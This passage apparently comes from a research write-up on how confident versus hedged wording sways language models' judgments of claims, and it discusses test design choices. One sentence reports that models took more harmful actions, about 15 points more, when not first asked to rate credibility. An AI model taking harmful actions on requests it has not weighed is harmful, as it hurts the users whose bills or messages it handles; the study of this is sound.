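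Asking about a fixed proposition avoids the problem of changed meaning but makes the task less realistic. The model can answer a direct question about octopus hearts from memory and ignore what the speaker wrote. A moderator's tool has to judge the whole message, and style may influence it more. Researchers could repeat the test with the question "Is this message accurate?", changing only the register, which doesn't alter the claim. If register had a much larger effect with this question, the main test would probably understate the effect of hedging too.

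A model's verdicts also don't reliably predict its actions, and asking for a verdict can make the model more careful. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the request for a credibility rating, harmful actions increased by an average of 15 percentage points. A test for systems that pay bills or send messages would therefore need a version that records how the model acts on confident and hedged requests without first asking it for a verdict.

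Randomly assigning hedges to claims removes the usual link between hedging and doubt. Researchers need to do this to measure how a hedge affects a model, but it doesn't show them how much weight a hedge deserves. To estimate that, they need independently fact-checked claims that people wrote for their own reasons, taken from the setting where the model will be used.
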